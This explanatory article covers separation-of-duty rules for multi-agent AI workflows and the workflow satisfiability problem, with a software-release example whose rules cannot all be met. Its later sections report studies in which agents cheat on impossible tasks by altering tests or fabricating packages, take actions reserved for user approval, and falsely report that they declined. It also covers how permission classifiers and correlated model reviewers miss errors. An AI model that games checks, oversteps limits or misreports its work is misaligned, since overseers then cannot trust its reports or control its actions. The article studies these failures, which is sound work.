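# When safety constraints on multi-agent workflows make tasks impossible to complete

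## Workflows, separation of duty and what makes a task impossible

A workflow is a set of steps that together complete a task, along with the order in which they may happen. Examples include paying a supplier and shipping a software change. Organizations set rules about who may perform which step and which steps must go to different parties, mostly to keep any one party from doing damage alone. These rules also apply to AI agents (language models that act through software tools), which now perform some of the steps. Rules that are each sensible can be impossible to satisfy together. Every way of assigning the steps then breaks at least one rule, so the task cannot be completed while all the rules hold.

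*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (Dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as a conflict between business compliance (the work follows the policy) and business continuity (the work doesn't stop). An administrator with a stuck workflow can grant somebody extra permissions, which violates the policy's intent, or cancel the work, which sacrifices continuity. In security terms, *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) treats a workflow that nobody can execute as a denial of service, in this case caused by the organization itself.

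### Why organizations split sensitive work

Separation of duty (accountants say "segregation of duties") is the requirement that different parties perform certain steps. *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999) gives everyday examples: a safe that opens only with two keys held by two people, a business trip that both the department manager and an accountant must approve, and a conference paper that goes to three impartial referees. Separation of duty makes fraud harder because several people must cooperate to commit it.

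Separation of duty also helps catch honest mistakes. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Segregation of Duties*, warns that when one employee takes in cash, banks it and later balances the account, errors, fraud and theft are more likely to go unnoticed. For AI agents, catching mistakes is probably the more important reason, since much of the worry about them is that a second agent will miss what the first one missed.

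Purchasing is the classic case. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any arrangement in which one employee issues a purchase order, matches the delivery and the invoice against it, and authorizes the payment. The research literature has its own version, which Crampton (2005), in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution*, set out in six steps. Somebody creates a purchase order, and somebody approves it before it goes to the supplier. When the goods arrive, one person signs a goods received note and another countersigns it. Somebody creates the payment once the invoice comes in, and somebody approves that payment at the end. Goods and invoice can arrive in either order, so the workflow doesn't fix which of the two the company handles first. Crampton adds five rules:

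- The approver of the order must be more senior than its creator.
- The creator of the order must sign for the goods.
- The countersigner must be somebody other than the signer.
- The creator of the order must not create the payment.
- The approver of the payment must be more senior than its creator.

Most of these requirements separate duties. The requirement that the creator of the order also sign for the goods is instead a binding of duty, which means that one party must perform both steps.

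Even this short list of rules implies further constraints. Whoever creates the order must sign for the goods and must not create the payment, so nobody can both sign for the goods and create the payment. The rules also require at least three people. The order and the payment have different creators, and each creator needs approval from somebody more senior. In an office of two, one creator has no superior and so can't get approval. Three people are enough if one outranks the other two.

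The Washington auditor reports that local governments with fewer than 20 or even 10 employees struggle to separate duties. Where separation isn't possible, the University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* requires a detailed supervisory review instead. A software team with three agents and two engineers is small enough to have the same problem.

### The problem stated exactly

A *principal* is a person or an agent deployment that can take on a step, where a deployment is one running installation of a model with its own identity and permissions. (Older papers use "user" for principal and often "task" for step.) *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, likewise counts users, agents and services as principals. Earlier authors knew that software might perform steps, but they assumed it acted for a human user and treated that user as the principal. Once deployments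 are principals too, someone has to decide when two principals are different enough for a separation rule to work.

An *authorization* is a rule that lists the principals who may perform a given step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that having the means to do something is different from being authorized to do it, so an agent can have a deployment tool available and still lack the authorization to use it. A *constraint* is a rule that limits which combinations of principals may perform two or more steps. A *plan* assigns one principal to each step.

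*On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2013) describes a workflow with a set of steps S, a set of principals U, a set of constraints C, and a set A of authorized pairs, where (s, u) is in A if principal u may perform step s. A plan is a function π: S → U that assigns each step to a principal.

- The plan is *authorized* if (s, π(s)) is in A for every step s.
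- It satisfies a separation of duty between steps s and s′ if π(s) ≠ π(s′), and a binding of duty if π(s) = π(s′). Other constraints work the same way: each one covers some of the steps and permits certain assignments of principals to them.
- The plan is *valid* if it is authorized and satisfies every constraint in C.

The *workflow satisfiability problem* (WSP) is to decide whether a valid plan π: S → U exists for a given S, U, A and C. The workflow is *satisfiable* if at least one valid plan exists and *unsatisfiable* otherwise.

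The question no longer depends on the order of the steps, and *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* (2016) states the WSP with those four ingredients alone. If two steps must go to different principals, it does not matter which comes first. More generally, Crampton proved in 2005 that an assignment valid for one permitted order is valid for all of them, provided the constraints mean the same thing in either order for any two steps whose order is free. The definition assumes that each step happens once, so loops, such as a reviewer sending a change back for rework, need separate treatment.

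Satisfiability is a fairly weak property, since a workflow needs only one valid plan to have it. Crampton gives an example with two steps, where only one person, u, may perform the second step and nobody may perform both. If u performs the first step, that run of the workflow cannot finish, because nobody is left for the second. If somebody else is authorized for the first step, the workflow is still satisfiable, and the run failed because of how the steps were assigned. If u is the only person authorized for the first step too, the workflow is unsatisfiable, because no assignment of people to steps can complete it.

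### Where the problem comes from

Dos Santos and Ranise date the field to a 1997 conference paper by Bertino and colleagues, which grew into the 1999 article. The article's main example is a tax refund. A clerk prepares a cheque, two managers each approve or reject it, a third manager collects their decisions and makes the final one, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. Bertino and colleagues wrote such rules as clauses of a logic program, and built a planner that worked out the permitted assignments of people to tasks before the workflow started. In 2004 Tan, Crampton and Gunter pointed out in *The Consistency of Task-Based Authorization Constraints in Workflow Systems* that a workflow can span several units or organizations, each with its own security policy, which makes it hard to predict how their constraints will interact.

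Crampton's 2005 paper then addressed satisfiability directly. It defined satisfiability independently of any particular access control system and gave an algorithm meant to decide quickly whether a workflow is satisfiable, but the algorithm was wrong. Wang and Li reported the error in 2007 in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, after confirming it with Crampton. Their paper also named the WSP and showed that it is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast on every large case).

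The 2005 algorithm goes wrong because it checks the steps two at a time. Suppose a different person must do each of three steps, and the same two people are authorized for all of them. Every pair of steps passes the test, but the task is impossible because it needs three people. A manager who checks each new rule against the existing ones, one by one, can make the same mistake.

Wang and Li (2010), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems*, the journal version, translated the workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) into a standard logic problem so that existing solvers could work on it. Dos Santos and Ranise counted 78 papers on the WSP and related problems up to mid-2017. Work on AI has begun to draw on this research. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) cites Bertino and colleagues in explaining that security often depends on which principal performs each task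 and in what order, as well as on who holds each permission.

### A software change with five layers of rules

Suppose a team that includes two people, h1 and h2, ships software with the help of three agents. The agents are deployments a1 and a2, which run model A, and b1, which runs model B. A *model family* is all the deployments that run the same underlying model, so a1 and a2 belong to one family and b1 to another. Each change goes through five steps.

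| Step | Work | Authorized principals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | Write the change | a1, a2 |
| s2 | Review it | a1, a2, b1 |
| s3 | Security check | b1, h1 |
| s4 | Approve it | h1, h2 |
| s5 | Deploy it | a1, a2, b1 |

With only these authorizations, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 valid plans, including alarming ones such as a1 writing, reviewing and deploying the change. Five parts of the organization therefore each add a layer of rules. In the table, "s2 ≠ s1" means that different principals must perform s1 and s2.

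| Layer | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| R1 | s2 ≠ s1 |
| R2 | s3 ≠ s1 and s3 ≠ s2 |
| R3 | s4 ≠ s3 and s5 ≠ s1 |
| R4 | The reviewer's model family differs from the writer's |
| R5 | The deployer's model family differs from the writer's, and s5 ≠ s2 |

R1, the engineering lead's rule, is that nobody reviews their own code, and few people would argue with it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system with the same rule for governing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its governed mode, the author of a version can't publish it, even with a reviewer's rights. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* goes further for code written by GitHub's own agent. Where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the user whom Copilot asks for a review doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve. In an earlier wording, GitHub applied this to whoever had asked Copilot for the change, which in effect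 treats that person as a co-author.

Agents can now also approve code. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a pull request requires, though the option is off by default. Once an agent's approval counts, it matters who wrote the code.

The security team asks for R2 because it wants the check done by somebody who hasn't already formed a view of the change. The tax office has a third manager weigh the decisions of the first two for much the same reason. Half of R2 currently has no effect, because no principal is authorized both to write code and to run the security check. The security team would still want that half, in case somebody later lets b1 write code.

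R3 is the sort of rule that internal auditors borrow from finance. If h1 runs the security check and then gives the final approval, h1 is signing off on h1's own work. A writer who can also deploy has a direct route into production, like a clerk who both prepares and issues a refund cheque. Under a similar rule in Edinburgh's purchasing rules, whoever approves a purchase shouldn't also authorize the payment.

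R4 is new with AI. Under the first three layers, a1 can write a change and a2 can review it, which satisfies R1 even though both run the same model. In 2007, Wang and Li pointed out that requiring two different people does little to deter fraud if the two are close relatives, so they let constraints refer to relationships between users as well as to their identities. R4 applies the same idea to model families. A group responsible for AI risk might well propose it after reading the research on how models judge each other.

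That research supports R4 up to a point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading other models' answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect is strongest for models from its own provider or family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how much the defects reported by two reviewers overlap. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models. A second model therefore adds some findings that a second copy of the first would not, but the difference is modest, and the study did not test whether the reviewers' errors are correlated. There is also evidence that larger and more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so a reviewer from another family is less independent than the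 rule's wording might suggest.

The operations team, which has to deal with the consequences of whatever reaches production, adds R5. The deployer is the last party that could refuse a bad change. If model A has a blind spot that let a flaw into the code, another instance of model A is a poor choice for deployer. The other half of R5 keeps the reviewer from deploying, so that one agent's misjudgment can't get a change through two of the five steps. The evidence for R5 is weaker than for R4, since grading answers and reviewing code are different jobs from deploying it. R5 is still a reasonable precaution, and an operations team that had just dealt with a bad release would have little trouble getting it adopted.

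All five layers together leave no valid plan. Four plans remained after R4, including one in which a1 writes, b1 reviews, h1 runs the security check, h2 approves and a2 deploys. R5 rules out a2 as the deployer because a2 runs the same model as the writer. Only model A deployments may write, so b1 is the only possible reviewer under R4 and the only possible deployer under R5. But R5 also requires the reviewer and the deployer to be different.

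This may go unnoticed on the day R5 takes effect. If the workflow software checks only the rules that apply to the current step, a1 writes the next change, b1 reviews it, h1 finds no security problem and h2 approves it, all within the rules. The problem is discovered only at the deployment step, when nobody is allowed to deploy the change.

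## What people and agents do when the rules block the work

When the rules let nobody deploy a change, someone who wants it in production may loosen or ignore a rule, because that is quicker than waiting for the rules to be fixed. The closest evidence on how people behave in that position comes from software developers who grew tired of approving an agent's actions. For agents, researchers published several tests in 2026 that use tasks with no legitimate way to finish.

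### Developers and permission prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges the agent's actions) allows safe actions and blocks dangerous ones. After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change and gives detailed figures on how people had responded to the permission prompts.

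Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and many arranged to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule by hand, a standing permission for some type of shell command. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command outright, and another 43% whose rules amounted to nearly the same thing, such as allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

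Someone who writes an allow-rule to avoid one annoying prompt also approves every later command of that type. An operations team could do the same with a stuck deployment. If it exempts model A's deployments from R5 to get today's change out, every later change will also go out without the protection R5 was supposed to give.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would have approved those too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. Still, users evidently do object when a question is substantial and infrequent.

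Anthropic also tested whether people would catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

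The gap is very large, but 13.6% is probably a poor guide to how developers behave at work. The testers weren't on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known what was normal in that environment. Part of the decline over a session may also have occurred because the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. And Anthropic was testing its own product, in an announcement that argued for making it the default.

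Other evidence on the classifier is more mixed. Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports that the classifier at the time missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. The post calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for high-stakes infrastructure.

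Prompt fatigue also has a different cause from unsatisfiability. A developer facing the fiftieth prompt can still follow the rule by reading the command, though this is tedious. When a workflow has no valid plan, nobody can complete it while following the rules. That might make people quicker to weaken a rule, since they have no other way to finish. It might instead make them slower, because a dead end is rare and conspicuous, and deciding how to respond is more like judging a plan than clicking through a prompt. The Claude Code data can't settle this, but they are more directly relevant to step s4 of the software example, where h1 or h2 approves one change after another. Those approvals could become a formality even in a satisfiable workflow.

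### Three ways an impossible task can end

An agent that reaches a blocked step usually has no authority to change the rules. It can stop and report that the task is impossible, which gives a person the chance to repair the workflow. It can keep trying other approaches until it runs out of time or budget. Or it can break a rule to finish the task, which is the hardest of the three to notice afterwards because the task looks complete.

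Studies of impossible tasks differ in which of these outcomes they count, so their results are easy to misread. An agent that keeps trying within the rules until it hits a step limit does well in a study of rule-breaking and badly in a study of wasted effort.

### Whether agents notice

To stop and report, an agent has to notice that the task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents can, using FeasiGen, a method that makes solvable tasks impossible by removing tools. They began with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. Three models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept those that all three had solved with at least one tool in common. They then removed the shared tools, so a task involving a payment might lose its payment tool, which left 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators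 checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible, so roughly one in twenty may still have been solvable.

Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if it wasn't. The main measure is the false-continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model carried on. It ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Runs that carried on until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as runs that stopped early. FeasiGen removes tools and adds no rules, so it tests whether models stop before wasting effort but not whether they break rules. The models were also explicitly told to check feasibility first, which is more help than many agents get in ordinary use.

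Planner–executor teams, in which one model works out the steps and another carries them out, did better than single agents. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly continued on 54.6% of tasks, but on only 7.3% when it planned for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B went from 57.8% alone to 4.1% or 2.6% as a planner, depending on the executor. GPT-5.5 improved less, from 23.5% to between 12.6% and 17.5%. The paper reports an "average" fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures match one model and one team in its tables. Averaging all the models and all the teams gives about 49% and 12%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to identify the capabilities a task needs before the team calls any tools, so it notices a missing capability sooner.

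A low false-continue rate can also come from excessive caution, since a team that refused every task would have a rate of zero. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other has a single change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and guessing can't be expected to score above 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined or asked about.

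Of the benchmark's eight categories, tasks with conflicting constraints are the closest to an unsatisfiable workflow. Models completed 90% of the normal tasks in that category but recognized the conflict in only 41% of the altered ones. They passed 33% of these pairs, compared with 67% where the problem was a missing tool. FeasiGen's missing tools are therefore probably easier to spot than a conflict between rules.

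Even AgentAbstain's conflicts are easier to spot than the one in the software example, because an agent can detect them from its instructions before it starts. a1 would need the authorizations for all five steps and the rules from all five layers to predict that nobody will be able to deploy. If it has only the rules for writing code, it can't predict this, however capable the model is.

Liu and colleagues also looked at what the agents did on tasks they should have declined. In 59.9% of runs the agent declined and said so. In 17.8% it declined without saying so, which does no direct harm but gives the person in charge no information to act on. In 19.7% it went ahead with the task. In the remaining 2.6% it went ahead and then told the user that it had declined, which is the worst case because the user has no reason to check.

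Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A workflow with a dead end near its last step carries a similar risk. In the purchasing example, the company could order and receive the goods before discovering that nobody is allowed to approve the payment.

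### Reporting the conflict or breaking the rule

AgentAbstain's newest models date from the first half of 2026. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven software repairs. Each task combined a real bug with a test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions prohibited changing the tests. With no further pressure, none of the models edited the test file in any of the 46 valid runs.

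Under Zhang's instructions, with a limited set of tools, Fable referred the conflict to a human in all 6 valid runs, Gemini in 3 of 6 and Sol in 1 of 7. Other instructions, adapted from an earlier benchmark, told the agent to stop if the tests were flawed. Under these, no model referred the conflict to a human in any of 13 runs, although they still had that option. Telling an agent to stop is apparently not enough to make it report the problem as well.

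The results on rule-breaking are encouraging, but the samples are small and the agents had a lot of help. The opening message told them that the tests were contradictory and that changing them was out of scope, so they didn't have to discover either fact. The agents also followed the rule less reliably when a false message claimed that a human had authorized the edit. With that message, Sol changed the tests in 2 of 7 runs with a broader set of tools, and Gemini did so in 1 of 5 runs under the adapted instructions, though it reversed the edit on its next turn.

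With less explicit rules, agents can behave much worse. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The software's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or altered the tests, and Matter counted either as cheating. Matter classified the other runs as reported failures or, if they hit a limit, as unresolved. These categories nearly cover all three outcomes. The table shows the number of runs out of 16 in which each model cheated.

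| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special measures | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an explicit ban on substitutes | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

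No rule prohibited substitutes in the top row, so those runs show how strongly the agents pursued a passing test, not how readily they disobey. An earlier experiment by Matter is better evidence of disobedience. When the prompt for another setup agent explicitly banned substitutes, 15 of 24 runs still produced one, compared with 16 of 16 without the ban. In some logs, the agent mentioned the ban and then described the substitute as a normal part of the setup.

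Qwen's results also show that preventing rule-breaking can lead to wasted effort instead. Under the direct rule alone, it cheated in 3 runs, but in the other 13 it continued until it reached the 60-step limit. Once Qwen could file a report that ended the run, 15 of 16 runs ended with a reported failure. However, neither model used the reporting tool unless the agents also had a rule that told them what not to do.

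*ImpossibleBench*, the 2025 benchmark from which Zhang took the repair tasks, had already found that instructions to stop reduced GPT-5's cheating on complex code only from 66% to 54%, while the option of asking for human help reduced it to 9%, as Matter recounts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested a policy and a reporting channel on eight models. Together they cut the rate of rule-breaking shortcuts from 23.6% to 5.3%, and to zero for six of the models. All the remaining cases came from Gemini models, and one of those, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did worse than its baseline with either measure alone.

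Agents sometimes overstep when the obstacle is only an ordinary error. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) recorded unsafe behavior in 64.9% of runs with simulated errors such as missing files. In about half of those cases, the agent didn't tell the user.

### Limits that weaken as agents hand work on

An agent can also break a rule because the rule never reached it. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one task, the agents must check and prepare a batch of vendor payments but not issue any until the user approves. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout, and nobody attacks the system or plants misleading text. The permitted work can be completed within the limits, so *MasDrift* does not measure rule-breaking caused by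 an impossible task.

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. The rate was 0.7% in networks of equal agents and 11.7% in hierarchies, where supervisors divide up the work and pass it down. Among hierarchies, it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements, so an organization that looked only at completion would choose hierarchies.

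More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task for the others. Whether a lost limit led to a violation depended heavily on which model received the work. Hierarchies that used only GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the user's limits but took reserved actions in just 1.0% of tasks. Hierarchies that used only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano took them in 9.4%. When Sol led and Nano carried out the work, the rate was 24.9%, which testing each model separately would not have predicted.

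This result doesn't necessarily contradict FeasiGen, where dividing work between a planner and an executor helped, because the two studies measure different things. The same team could easily have a planner that is likely to notice a missing tool, because it lists what a task needs, and an executor that may not know what the user prohibited, because it receives only the planner's summary.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of preserving the limits. One passed a set of permissions down the chain, and each agent could narrow it but never widen it. This eliminated the reserved actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that some permitted work became impossible. The system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The other method checked every call against the user's original request, whatever the agents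 had told each other. Some reserved actions still got through, but the checks blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points. This method required a separate agent to first turn the user's request into a written policy with exactly one rule for each tool.

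## Writing the rules down so that they can be checked

The agent that wrote the policy for Xu and colleagues' checks worked from just one request by one user. An organization with a workflow like the software example has to work from several documents, written by different people for different reasons. To check the documents together, somebody must turn each sentence into an authorization if it concerns one step, or a constraint if it connects two or more. For example, "Only engineers approve production changes" is an authorization for s4, and "Nobody approves a change they checked themselves" is a constraint on s3 and s4.

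### Where the rules come from

Many separation rules start in a control catalogue, a list of safeguards that organizations adopt and adapt. One example is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-5 requires an organization to choose and document which duties to separate, and to define access authorizations that support the separation. The catalogue gives examples, such as keeping the people who administer access control out of audit administration, but it doesn't specify whether a code reviewer may also deploy code. Another control, AC-3(2), requires two authorized individuals to approve whichever commands the organization selects. NIST suggests rotating this duty among different people to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of waiting for two approvals when public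 safety needs an immediate response.

Neither control includes a method for counting agents. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI, including multi-agent systems, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). (A September 2026 executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By late October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper and one outline, which covers predictive AI.

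Law can be much more specific. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. An organization may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The obligation doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, the date set for this class of system by an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

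Most of this provision translates easily. The two verification steps, v1 and v2, both come before any action. Their authorization lists contain only suitably trained people, which excludes every agent, and the constraint v1 ≠ v2 requires a different person for each step. The word "separately" is harder to translate, because a plan records who performs each step but not what they saw beforehand. The plan is still valid if the second person sees the first person's answer before looking at the images, so the software has to hide that answer.

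Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one organization and to include the system's operator, so an office of two can comply with the law. If company policy also bars the operator from verifying, the same work needs three people, and that office can't do it without breaking the policy.

The remaining rules come from company policy and AI safety policy, and each is usually kept by its owner. In the software example, R1 might be a repository setting, R2 part of a security standard, and R3 a line in the auditors' list of controls. R4 would be in an AI risk policy and R5 in the operations team's release instructions. NIST warns that violations of separation can span several systems, because somebody may collect incompatible permissions in different places, and it advises organizations to consider all of those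 systems when they write the policy. But reading the rules one system at a time also hides the opposite problem, since R4 and R5 each look fine to anybody who sees only one of them. A shared list of the rules, with each one's owner, original wording and steps, would at least show the two together.

### What counts as two different principals

The rule "Nobody reviews their own code" is clear enough for people. For agents, it needs a definition of "own", because a deployment can run many sessions at once, share an account with another deployment and use the same model as a third.

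The table shows how many valid plans remain under R1 to R3 for each meaning of "different". The counts assume that every agent step starts a new process (a separate running session), that one platform team operates all three agents, and that h1 is accountable for a1 and a2 while h2 is accountable for b1. The authorizations alone allowed 72 plans.

| Two principals are different if they have different... | Who counts as one principal | Valid plans |
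| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes | Each agent session; h1; h2 | 54 |
| Credentials | a1; a2; b1; h1; h2 | 16 |
| Model families | a1 and a2; b1; h1; h2 | 2 |
| Operators | a1, a2 and b1; h1; h2 | 0 |
| Accountable humans | a1, a2 and h1; b1 and h2 | 0 |

Counting each process as a separate principal makes the rules almost useless for agents, because a1 can write a change, review it in a second session and deploy it in a third. Counting by credential (the account or key a principal uses to identify itself) prevents this, provided each deployed agent has its own. If a1 and a2 share a service account, only 2 of the 16 plans remain.

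Counting by model family also leaves 2 plans. Either a1 or a2 writes the change, b1 reviews and deploys it, h1 runs the security check and h2 approves. R4 is R1 counted by model family, and the first half of R5 is R3's rule about the writer and deployer, counted the same way. The rules that the AI risk group and the operations team thought they were adding therefore mostly apply existing rules to model families. The other half of R5, which separates the reviewer from the deployer, eliminates both plans.

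Under the last two ways of counting, the workflow is impossible to complete even without R4 and R5. If all agents with one operator count as one principal, R1 is impossible to satisfy because only agents may write or review. If each agent counts as the person accountable for it, R1 and R2 together require three different parties for the first three steps, but the team has only two people. Reassigning the agents between h1 and h2 wouldn't help.

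The right count depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. If the risk is a stolen key, the rule should count credentials. If the risk is fraud, it should probably count accountable humans, since one person could direct several agents. The risk that agents share blind spots is a reason to count distinct models. Different rules can use different counts, as long as each states which it uses.

The count also has to match what the system really allows. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, in 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For each outcome, it identified the smallest group of principals (people, agents and model-based reviewers) that could bring it about.

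In two of Codex's modes, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required a reviewer as well as the agent. In Full Access mode the agent could achieve all 599 alone, so the setting's main effect was to remove the reviewer. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but not its command line. Chen and colleagues found that Plan and the less restricted Build mode allowed the same 537 outcomes, each achievable by one principal. An authorization list can be wrong in the same way. If a1 isn't on the list for s5 but has a command line and production credentials, it can still deploy.

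Adding agents doesn't necessarily increase separation either. A new agent may be able to do alone what the existing one could already do, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication. Separation increases only if both agents have to take part. The child agents that Codex can start have the same authority as their parent, so they are replicas.

This method counts the principals who have to participate, but it doesn't measure how independent their judgment is. Codex averages 1.467 principals per outcome whether a person or a model called Guardian reviews the agent's requests. Whether Guardian is as good a second party as a person depends on which mistakes it catches.

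### Whether different models make different mistakes

R4 assumes that a reviewer from another model family will catch mistakes that another copy of the writer's model would miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of the problem, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. *False agreement* occurs when both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

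false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.36, both will accept the same 16.6% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model whose errors correlate at 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%. Halving one model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 10.4%.

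Those two correlations are averages within and across families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them in 15 open-weight models by reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Measured false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way of reading the activations, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so mixing families didn't help. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which suggests that the choice of models matters far more than whether they share a family. However, the models judged short factual claims, which is very different from reviewing code, and the study didn't include the leading proprietary models.

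*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the paper's formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.4. Ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5.

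Choosing models from different providers didn't make their errors less correlated. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, too rarely for their independence to be much use. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three-provider group.

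Even a different kind of automated judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models also correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper alternative for grading against a rubric. One possible cause is unstated conventions in the grading, which changing the model wouldn't fix. A vague instruction to the reviewer in s2 could have the same effect.

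Families may still matter somewhat, but R4 probably defines them too narrowly. It allows a reviewer to run the next version of the writer's model, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer. Grouping models by developer would exclude that reviewer but shrink the pool again.

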